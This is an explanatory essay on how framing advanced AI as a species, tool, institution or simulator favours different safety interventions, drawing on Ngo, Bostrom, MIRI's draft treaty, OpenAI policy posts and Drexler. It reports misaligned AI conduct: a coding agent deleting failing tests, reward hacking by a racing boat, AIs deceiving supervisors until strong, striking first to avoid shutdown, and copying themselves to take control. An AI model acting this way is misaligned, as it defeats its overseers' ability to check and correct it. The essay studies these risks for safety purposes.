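# Species, tool, institution or simulator: how descriptions of advanced AI favour different safety interventions

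## Four descriptions of advanced AI and what a description can change

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause serious harm and how people could prevent it. People in the field agree much more about how current systems are built than about what kind of thing an advanced AI is. Some describe it as a new species that may outcompete humans. Others call it a tool, or compare it with an institution such as a market or a bureaucracy. Still others treat the underlying software as a simulator that can play many characters. Each description implies some idea of what could go wrong, and so makes certain remedies look natural and others irrelevant.

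Sociologists call such descriptions frames. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, define frames as "interpretive schemas that structure collective cognition". They interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and found that people used frames partly to settle who is responsible for what AI does to society. A narrower sense is enough for AI safety. Here, a frame describes what kind of thing AI is and carries assumptions about where danger comes from and what people can do about it. A safety intervention is anything people do to reduce harm from AI, whether they change the model, its surroundings, its makers or society.

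### Language models, agents and misalignment

Much of the current argument concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. It writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and starting again. Developers set up a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the predictions are wrong, so nobody writes the rules for prediction by hand.

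This learning happens in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which will continue whatever text someone gives it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that prediction demands a lot of a model. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, for example, it needs some grasp of how long multiplication works.

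Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. They often use human ratings to judge the replies. In mathematics and programming, they can check the answers automatically instead.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an agent as a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight. Developers make one by adding software that lets a model plan ahead, use a web browser or a code editor, and carry out many steps in a row. Misalignment means that an AI acts against what its developers or users intend. A small example is a coding agent that deletes failing tests when a user asks it to make them pass. Misuse is different because the system does what a malicious user wants.

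### The four frames

The species frame presents AI as a new kind of agent with its own goals that may come to outcompete humans. Richard Ngo sets it out in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do.) Ngo argues that humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate large societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better at this than people and do not want to obey, Ngo writes, "humanity might become only Earth's second most powerful 'species'". Ngo puts "species" in quotation marks, and the argument does not depend on AIs being biological. It assumes that AIs will be much more intelligent than humans, that they will pursue large-scale goals on their own, that those goals will conflict with human ones, and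 that the arrival of such AIs would give them control of the future.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They complain that utopians and pessimists alike treat AI as akin to "a separate species", whereas they see it as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label does not mean that AI is unimportant. Under the tool frame, AI is an artefact that people build for a purpose and can control.

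In the institution frame, AI is something like a market, bureaucracy or office-holder, which organises people or holds power over them. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) offer one version of this frame in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They call large models "a new kind of cultural and social technology" and place them in a line with print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. A market price compresses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, which people can use without understanding the whole economy. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues think that a language model compresses the written record in a similar way, and that it loses detail as a price does.

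The simulator description starts from pretraining. A model that has learned to continue novels, speeches and forum arguments has had to learn how a wide range of people talk and behave. Marks and colleagues therefore describe language models as "actors or authors capable of simulating a vast repertoire of characters", of which the assistant is one. They build their persona selection model on that idea, using "persona" for a character, with traits and goals, that a language model can enact. In their view, the right way to make a useful and well-behaved assistant depends a good deal on whether one is dealing with an inflexible program, an alien or a digital human.

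The four frames do not all describe the same systems. Ngo was writing in 2020 about systems that nobody had yet built. Farrell and colleagues were writing about the models of 2025, and they grant that some future artificial system might be an agent in the full sense, so one could accept both accounts without contradiction. But this reconciliation is weaker than it looks, because companies already sell language models as agents, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code as examples. Farrell and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which an agent revises its picture of the world as evidence comes in and designs new goals, but a system that meets only the looser definition could still do a lot of damage.

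### Four questions that a description answers

Suppose that a group of researchers sets out to make AI safe and has no settled theory of what it is dealing with. The description it adopts will do some of the work that a theory would have done, because it suggests answers to four questions before any experiment begins:

1. Where does the danger come from?
2. What should people act on?
3. Which experts are competent to act?
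4. What would count as success?

The answers affect whom the group hires and what it measures. For example, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the ways people humanise AI, discusses an alternative to talk of artificial minds. This alternative shifts attention from an agent's supposed mental life to the knowledge, practices and institutions on which its output depends. The software is the same under both descriptions, but the second calls for more work from sociologists and less from psychologists.

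| Frame | Source of danger | What to act on | Competent experts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Capable agents whose goals conflict with human goals | What the agents can reach, and whether anyone builds them | AI safety and security researchers | Humans stay in control, whatever the agents want |
| Tool | Faulty design, careless or hostile use | The artefact, its instructions and its setting | Engineers, product-safety regulators | The artefact does what people built it to do, and they can stop it |
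| Institution | Unchecked power, distorted information | Owners, rules and procedures | Social scientists, lawyers | Those with power answer for it, and people can contest decisions |
| Simulator | A harmful character that the model has learned to enact | Training text, prompts and the assistant's persona | Researchers who study how training shapes character | The assistant remains a trustworthy character in unfamiliar situations |

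Some of these answers are explicit in the sources. Farrell and colleagues give social scientists the task of mapping AI's effects, and note that libel law developed around print and deposit insurance around banking. Ngo proposes that, until AIs are better than people at safety research, humans can improve their chances of keeping control by coordinating to deploy transparent systems "in constrained ways". Other answers are inferences about what someone who accepted the description would look for.

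Each description favours a different intervention. The species frame favours containment, which means limiting what an AI can reach or do, or preventing anyone from building it, whatever its goals. The tool frame favours specification, which means stating what a system should and should not do, precisely enough to train or check against. The institution frame favours governance, which means rules, bodies and procedures that constrain AI systems and the people who build and use them. The simulator frame treats the AI in a conversation as a character, so it favours shaping that character.

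### How metaphors have shaped technology policy

The suspicion that a description can have this much influence predates the debate about AI. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas reviewed the scholarship on metaphor in technology law and identified five stages at which metaphors have an effect.

A description of AI can have an effect as early as the invention stage. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigns against American ideas attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the analogy between man and machine, and computers came to be seen as "tools to think with" and not "thinking machines". Soviet research moved towards managing large complex systems, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. In the United States,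 the military research agency DARPA spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on a programme to build "machines that think".

Next, metaphors influence who studies a technology's effects. The analogy between software code and legal text, for instance, drew lawyers into the study of code. Metaphors also help set the regulatory agenda. Vivid descriptions of injuries helped the campaigns to ban blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, though they helped the campaign against "killer robots" less. Once an issue is on the agenda, the words used to describe it make some policy options more prominent. Calling AI a "product" suggests product-safety law, which Maas thinks can miss risks that arise during development. Finally, metaphors affect legislation and court cases. In copyright suits over the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, the plaintiffs called the systems "collage tools" that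 store compressed copies of artists' work. Critics replied that the models store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Under that comparison, training might count as fair use or fall outside copyright law.

The term "cyberspace" illustrates the four questions. For over a decade, the US military used it for the internet and related systems, which it treated as another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. Under this description, the danger comes from hostile forces inside the domain, interventions target one's own position and operations there, the experts are military commanders, and success is something like superiority over the adversary. According to Maas, the framing expanded the military's role in cybersecurity, supported the creation of US Cyber Command, and affected how international law came to apply to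 cyber operations.

Other names for the internet suggest different policies. Maas quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who observes that "Information Superhighway" implies national funding and federal regulation, while "World Wide Web" suggests organic growth that is presumably beyond regulation. People who thought of the internet as a highway would worry about breakdowns and bottlenecks, and would call in engineers. Maas calls a metaphor like "cyberspace" foundational, meaning that it is so embedded in policy that people may no longer notice it is a metaphor.

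Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five groups, by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what unintended effects it has. Maas also lists the policy issues that each analogy emphasises. "Field of science" favours openness over secrecy. "Optimization process" draws attention to systems that pursue the wrong target, and to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the intended task. In civilian settings, "weapon" raises the issues of proliferation and traceability.

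This atlas covers three of the four frames but has no entry for a simulator. "Tool" has its own entry, listed with issues of reliability and engineering. The institution frame appears under "intelligence technology", which includes markets and bureaucracies and is listed with questions of bias and of whether a delegate serves the person who delegated. The closest entry to the species frame is "next evolutionary stage or successor".

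These pairings are Maas's reading of the literature, and Maas did not test whether officials who hear a given analogy go on to adopt the matching policy. Maas also holds that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems reasonable for data as "oil" or "sunlight", two other examples in the review. It is harder to accept for the four frames, because they come with claims about the world that may be false. If AIs never pursue large-scale goals of their own, Ngo's argument fails, even if the word "species" was useful for getting attention.

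A match between a frame and a recommendation does not show that the frame caused the recommendation. Officials who already wanted a larger military role online had good reason to like the word "cyberspace". In the Soviet case, the political campaign came first and the preference for "tools" followed from it. A frame also does not fix a single remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool, but the main approach they recommend for catastrophic risk is resilience, not better specification. To isolate a framing effect, which is a change in recommendations caused by the description alone, researchers have to hold the facts fixed and vary the words, as psychologists have done with metaphors for crime.

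Research on AI metaphors has grown quickly since Maas's review, but little of it helps here. *Metaphors for AI*, a survey on the blog Making Science Public, reports no academic analysis of the metaphors used in AI safety, such as "guardrails" and "alignment". It does include Jack Stilgoe's response to a headline in which the head of Anthropic warned that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path. Stilgoe asked whether we shouldn't take a different path if this one is dangerous. Without such studies, the most useful evidence is a document whose author argues from a description of AI to a remedy in steps that a reader can check, though the author may still have chosen the remedy first.

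## AI as a second species and the case for containment

Ngo's second species argument has steps of this kind, so someone who wants to avoid its conclusion can ask what would make each one fail. The comparison with animals is only the starting point. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the name "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes much more intelligent machines. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, an AI Impacts page that collects versions of the argument, also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who summarises it as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." Carlsmith likes the intuition but calls it very far from airtight logic.

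In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo tries to tighten the second-species argument by dividing it into four premises: AIs will become more intelligent than humans, they will autonomously pursue large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with human ones, and the AIs will gain control of the future. The argument needs all four, so the probability that it holds is P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3), where each term assumes that the earlier premises are true. If each term is 80 per cent, the total is about 41 per cent. An intervention that cut one term to 10 per cent and left the others unchanged would reduce the total to about 5 per cent. Ngo gives no numbers, but is most confident in the first premise, followed by the fourth, the third and then the second.

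### Four ways to block the conclusion

Limiting capability would block the first premise. Ngo expects AIs to do most AI research eventually. How fast they improve after that depends on how large each gain in intelligence is compared with the one before. Suppose an AI's intelligence increases by δ. If this lets it design a successor that improves by more than δ, and the pattern continues, progress accelerates. If each gain is half the previous one, the gains are δ, δ/2, δ/4 and so on, and never total more than 2δ. Nobody knows the ratio, and it could change along the way. Ngo thinks progress will speed up at some point but is much less sure when. A cap on capability could specifically target this feedback loop. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes on behalf of OpenAI that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today, and that the company should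 not pursue it until it can do so safely.

The second premise fails if developers build intelligent systems that are not agents with large goals. Ngo divides goal-directedness into six abilities: understanding that one is part of the world, planning, choosing plans by their outcomes, weighing distant or long-term effects, pursuing a single plan coherently, and adapting that plan as circumstances change. A calculator has none of these abilities, while a satnav has a little of the third because it reroutes drivers around congestion. Even a very knowledgeable system could lack the ability to plan, or any preference about outcomes, if it only answered questions.

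The usual reason for expecting AIs to seek power does not apply to every intelligent system. Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that self-preservation and resources help with a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek both. But an agent with small or short-term goals has little use for either. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* leaves open whether the thesis applies to the goals that advanced AI is likely to have, and discusses Eric Drexler's alternative, in which advanced AI consists of many separate services and need not seek power.

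Ngo predicted that economic pressure would push developers towards agents, because agents are more useful, and it has. Lehane reports that AI agents can now do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. So planning is no longer hypothetical, but it is less clear whether AI will have large-scale goals. Ngo remarked in reply to a reader that someone who wants a coffee does not order ten to make sure that one arrives. An AI might keep its goals within similar bounds. Ngo also admits that the argument about goals may rely too much on anthropomorphism, though it is hard to see how else to reason about what a generally intelligent system would do.

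Shaping an AI's goals would block the third premise. An AI could have all six abilities and still be harmless, since an agent whose goal is to remain subordinate to humans might never seek influence. But human desires are complicated, and the tools for instilling goals are crude. Rewards in training strengthen whatever dispositions happened to score well rather than instilling a goal directly, and these dispositions may generalise badly. For example, an AI rewarded for gathering resources in a small simulated world might come to want as many resources as possible everywhere.

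The fourth premise is about control, and Ngo does not think it follows from the other three. A modern human who landed in the stone age with only modern knowledge would probably not take over the world. That person could be in only one place at a time, could not travel or send messages quickly, and would have no infrastructure. An AI, by contrast, costs far more to train than to run, so once one exists, many copies are cheap. A misaligned superintelligence with internet access could make thousands of copies of itself, and Ngo thinks "second species" becomes the more appropriate term at that point.

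Whether humans could keep or regain control then depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what it is planning, how tightly they constrain its use, and how well they coordinate. As an example of constrained use, Ngo describes an AI on secure hardware that can take only actions people have approved in advance. Ngo thinks this would be safer, but unlikely in a competitive market.

Containment would also help more with some disasters than with others. In scenarios from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a single AI makes technological breakthroughs and seizes control, so secure hardware is an obvious defence. In one from Paul Christiano, AIs gain influence without having to escape, because people give it to them inside companies and institutions, until society could no longer recover if many of the AIs failed together.

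### Capability control and motivation selection

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts responses like these into two groups. Capability control limits what a system can do by confining it, giving it incentives to cooperate, deliberately keeping it weak, or installing tripwires that shut it down at signs of danger. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals. Developers could write down rules or goals for it, give it only modest ambitions, have it work out what people would want on reflection, or start with a mind that already has decent motives and make it more intelligent. Building less agentic AIs belongs partly to both groups because it changes both a system's capabilities and its goals.

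The idea of AI as a rival species favours capability control because a rival's good behaviour is weak evidence that it is friendly. Suppose an AI is either friendly or hostile, and is intelligent enough to know that people will shut it down if it misbehaves while it is weak. It will then behave well in either case, at least until a hostile AI expects to win. By Bayes' theorem, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses leaves their relative odds unchanged, so people could not use even ten thousand helpful answers to tell which kind of AI they had. People who think they are in this position will want protection that works whatever the AI's motives are, as armies plan around an opponent's weapons when they distrust its stated intentions.

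The two likelihoods may not be equal, however. *AGI safety from first principles* points out that AIs slightly less intelligent than humans may try to deceive their supervisors and get caught, which would be a warning about their successors. Researchers can also read and alter every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a foreign general's brain. They are far from understanding everything they read, but any progress weakens the case for ignoring motives.

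Bostrom also thought that containment would not be enough on its own. *Superintelligence* calls capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure", since people would eventually have to get a superintelligence's motives right unless they meant to keep it confined for ever. AI companies have kept both approaches. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report series from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, has separate chapters on limiting capabilities and on aligning behaviour.

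### From a rival species to a treaty

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draw the strictest policy from this line of thought. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and most of the reasoning is about motives. Developers train AIs rather than writing their goals by hand, so an AI may end up wanting something only loosely related to what the training rewarded. The book compares this with evolution, which favoured human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, yet people now drink sodas sweetened with sucralose, which provides almost no energy. A superintelligence whose goals had drifted in this way would not need to hate people to kill them, because it would have other uses for the planet.

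Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Bostrom that motives ultimately matter most. But they think that nobody yet knows how to select a superintelligence's motives and that no box would hold one, so they recommend the most extreme form of containment, which is not to build it.

In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty with this aim, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the coalition behind it. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and post-training of more than 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would stay legal under supervision. The upper limit is about a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. People could keep using existing models. The treaty would also prohibit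 research that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify, such as work on training strong models with much less computing power.

Verification relies mainly on chips, because inspectors can count them. Anyone with more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent, would have to keep them at declared sites under monitoring. If each chip manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the banned scale of 10²⁴ operations. They would reach 10²² in under three weeks, so a small hidden cluster could still do some unsupervised training. Forbidden research is harder to detect, so the draft depends more on whistleblowers and intelligence services to find it.

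None of these provisions depends on AI being a species, and a government that regarded AI purely as a weapon could sign the draft. The draft justifies them by citing misuse and instability between states as well as misaligned superintelligence, and it takes its methods from arms control.

### Creatures, alien minds and limits on capability

People can also call AI a creature without asking for containment. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (October 2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares the public to a child who is frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only furniture and clothes, but Clark writes that people who turn the light on AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark's main practical request is that the public force AI companies to publish more about misalignment, jobs and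 mental health. Calling AI a creature gives some support to this request, since people who meet an unfamiliar animal want to know how it behaves. But the case for disclosure doesn't depend on that description, because governments impose disclosure rules on banks too.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, used similar language in his September 2026 essay "An Alien Mind". The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'* (2026) quotes his view that AI is "grown more than designed", and that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". That is an argument for restraining capability, but Pachocki also cares about motives. Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind* (2026) lists the claim that alignment is the core problem of AI research among the key points of Pachocki's essay. The same description thus supports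 both of Bostrom's groups.

Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* linked to the essay when it announced a "new era" in which developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's safeguards into three stages: containing models in isolated environments during research, testing and closely monitoring them during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of models with tools and has restricted their internet access.

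Someone guarding against a hostile agent would want these measures, but so would an engineer who saw the model as a dangerous industrial process. Lehane's definition of misalignment supports the engineer's view, because a model can be misaligned by this definition without being conscious or intending harm.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, come closer to Ngo's argument in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Ngo makes the same comparison but speaks of a species rather than superintelligence. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

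Unlike Ngo's, their argument for a limit does not assume that AI's goals will conflict with human ones. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". An AI that wanted what people want could still leave them unable to check or correct it. This makes the case for limiting capability stronger than it would be if the problem were rivalry, because better motives would not remove the problem. But the argument requires people to value control for its own sake, and not only as protection against bad outcomes.

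OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A lower perplexity means better predictions. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the actual next word at position i in a text of N words, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ). A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

Perplexity is an odd measure to use for a limit defined relative to human ability. People are bad at predicting the next word, and Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models do it better. Perplexity can rank models against each other, but a model that passes the human score may be nowhere near superintelligence. Faisal reports that Pachocki also accepts that the scores are hard to compare between labs and miss gains from letting a model reason step by step. These problems with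 measuring capability would arise whether AI was a species or a tool.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, also notes that OpenAI's post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI does propose a test for the first limit: whether people can still monitor what models do. But the test will not constrain anyone until someone defines what counts as passing.

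*Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration from the campaigners Stop the Race to Replace Humans, asks for more and starts from the opposite description. It looks forward to "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" and treats superintelligence as dangerous because it would no longer be a tool. It would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. It also demands off-switches and opposes systems that can replicate themselves or resist shutdown.

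### Living with a second species

Two species can benefit each other instead of competing, a relationship biologists call mutualism. J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) took as its model the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other for reproduction and food. Licklider hoped that people and computers would work together as closely. But mutualism depends on each side needing the other, and it is unclear what a superintelligence would need from people in the long run.

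Altman once drew a different conclusion from the species comparison than the 2026 proposal does, though both start from the same fear. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he predicts conflict if two species both want to be dominant, and calls a merger of humans and AI "probably our best-case scenario".

Carlsmith opens the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024) with the second species argument, then asks how people should treat something so unlike themselves. One essay discusses Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears in Alaska, approached them gently, and died when one attacked. Carlsmith takes the danger seriously, but AIs might also have interests that matter morally, and the bear comparison is little help in working out what people would owe them. Carlsmith therefore wants people to consider extending to AIs some of the norms that help humans with different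 values get along, such as fairness and respect for boundaries, without assuming that AIs will reciprocate.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that companies' efforts to keep AI submissive would fail once it was much more intelligent than humans. He suggested giving AIs "maternal instincts" instead, because a baby controlling its mother is the only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. This is motivation selection, though it starts from the same premise about intelligence that leads others to favour containment. Evolution produced maternal care in animals whose young carry their genes, but Hinton did not know how engineers could produce it in software.

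Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein accept the rivalry between humans and AI and try to change the incentives. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they model humans and a misaligned AI as two players, each of whom can attack the other or leave it alone. Humans have reason to switch off an AI whose goals conflict with theirs, which gives the AI reason to strike first. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war.

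Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then trade, and an attacker would lose all future gains from trade. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful attack is worth a one-time gain of 10 to an AI and trade is worth 2 a year. An AI that expects trade to last more than five years does better by not attacking.

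A policy of strict containment would rule this out, because an AI that cannot own anything or refuse a deal has nothing to lose by attacking. The invented numbers also show that the proposal could fail as AIs become more capable, since an attack may gain them more and human labour may be worth less to them. AIs may still gain more by taking humans' land and power stations than by trading, even given the comparative advantage that economists would point to. Comparative advantage means only that a party that is better at everything gains more by leaving some tasks to others than by doing all the work itself.

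### Intelligence without dominance

The rivalry and coexistence views both rest on the assumption that greater intelligence would give AIs power. AI Impacts lists three objections to this, one of which is that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not clearly dominate them. A defender could plausibly reply that elephants and moths seldom want the same thing, and that intelligence matters most once it produces technology. But the argument would then be based only on humans, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

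Whether an AI is a second species in Ngo's sense depends on which abilities it has. A calculator is better than any human at arithmetic but controls nobody. The abilities Ngo specifies are those by which humans gain and keep control, such as coordinating large groups and developing new technology. An AI could surpass every mathematician and still lack them. This is a reason to test for the dangerous abilities directly rather than set limits by a single general score such as perplexity.

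A deeper objection is that humans may dominate other animals more because they can communicate and store what they know than because any individual is especially intelligent. Ngo's stone-age example supports this, since the modern visitor has the knowledge but not the society that makes it powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related claim that power matters more than intelligence. But the objection is less reassuring than it sounds, because a language model starts out by learning from the written record of human culture, and its copies could share what they learn much faster than people can. *AGI safety from first principles* lists replication and cultural learning among the ways AIs could go from human level to superintelligence. If culture is the source of human power, capping the intelligence of a single model would miss much of the danger. It would be more useful to limit how many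 copies run, how freely they communicate, and what money and infrastructure they can use.

The species comparison also assumes that humans are all on the same side. One reader asked Ngo where the "us" in "us" versus "the AI" comes from, since people are likely to enlist AIs in their conflicts with each other and remove constraints to win. Ngo also borrows an analogy from Russell, in which a message from space says that aliens will land within a century and people should prepare even if they doubt it. This analogy has the same problem, because aliens, unlike AIs, would not arrive already working for competing companies and governments. Containment has to bind those companies and governments as well as their AIs, and most of the obligations in MIRI's draft treaty fall on states and the people who own the chips.

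## AI as a tool and the case for specification

People who regard AI as a tool see little point in asking whose side it is on. A lathe doesn't take sides, but it can still injure its operator. Engineers address that danger by specifying what the machine is for, then using tests or proofs to show that it does only that. They can show that a system does its job by watching it work, but showing that it does nothing else is harder, because they have to rule out other behaviour in situations that nobody has tried. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI partly as a product, also starts from a system's intended purpose.

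### A boat that scored points without finishing

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes what became the standard example of a bad specification. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, to train an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and none for progress round the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

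Suppose, using invented numbers, that the course has 30 targets and takes two minutes to complete, while one turn round the lagoon takes ten seconds and hits three targets. A boat that finishes the course hits at most 30 targets, but one that circles for the same two minutes hits 36. If the boat learns to circle, the learning algorithm has worked correctly and the fault is in the score, which rewards circling more than finishing.

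This is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its literal objective without achieving what the designer wanted. DeepMind (2020) traces the boat's behaviour to a shaping reward, which designers give along the way because an agent rewarded only at the finish may never learn to reach it. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer gives each position s a value Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and rewards a move from s to s′ with Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A boat that circles back to where it began gains nothing overall, because its gains and losses cancel out. This works well for a race, but it requires the designer to know already what progress looks like, and nobody has such a function for being a good assistant.

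The score seemed reasonable beforehand. Most people who play racing games try to finish, so among them a high score is a fair sign of a good race. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines reward hacking as pursuing a stand-in for the true objective and doing worse at that objective after leaving a familiar range of behaviour. Laidlaw's remedy is to balance the score against closeness to some reference behaviour, such as normal human play. That would discourage the circling, though it could also discourage a new and better way to race.

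Clark and Amodei proposed engineering solutions: learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. Clark retold the boat story in 2025 as a reason for fear, in the essay that calls AI a creature, so the same example has been used to support descriptions of AI as both a tool and a creature.

### From tool AI to AI services

Holden Karnofsky had already proposed a way to avoid writing a perfect objective when he reviewed the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for the charity evaluator GiveWell. The institute wanted the first superintelligent agent to have a utility function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is) that matched human values. So people who thought of AI as a powerful rival were also asking for a very demanding specification. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) put the chance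 of disaster above 90 per cent even if 100 outstanding experts had checked the argument for the agent's safety, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

Karnofsky's alternative was a tool. An agent and a tool both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, whereas the tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and other actions that score well. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent locked in a box, because a tool has no goal that it could further by tricking the user.

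A tool needs a less exact specification because its user can reject a suggestion, as a driver can choose a different route. But safety then depends partly on the user's judgment. Most drivers can judge a route, but few people could find the flaw in a plan with ten thousand steps. A plan may also score well on P because of a side effect that P leaves out. This is the boat problem again, except that a person decides whether to go ahead.

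*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) applied similar thinking to the whole AI industry. In Drexler's model, called comprehensive AI services, AI systems perform tasks, including developing new AI systems. Progress in AI could therefore lead to further progress without any single agent rewriting its own code. Agents would be one class of product among others. Drexler's example of a safe service is translation, which could reach a superhuman level and draw on broad knowledge of the world while still only translating.

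Drexler also considered AI advisers, where manipulation is an obvious danger. If developers train an adviser to make a client's business succeed, manipulating the client may help. If they train it to estimate how the business would do under each of the client's options, manipulation doesn't improve the estimates. The adviser can then list the costs, benefits and risks of each option. Drexler accepted that competition might still favour appealing advice over good advice, and that AI services could help people build dangerous agents.

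Language models complicated this picture. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, and gave the impression that each task would have its own model, trained from scratch. Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thought that the abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though the technology had diverged far from anything expected. Both assessments can be right, because companies do sell bounded services. But when one model underlies the translator, the programmer and the medical adviser, only instructions and permissions restrict the translator to translation. The model still has its other abilities, so it is harder to show that the system does only what it is meant to do.

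### What a guarantee of safety has to prove

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of safety-critical AI should have to provide a quantitative guarantee. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. In their view, testing alone will not make AI similarly reliable. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release.

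Their formal definition has four parts:

- The policy π is the AI's behaviour. It gives the probability of each action, given everything the AI has observed and done so far.
- The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It can return more than one because nobody can defend a single distribution for something like human behaviour.
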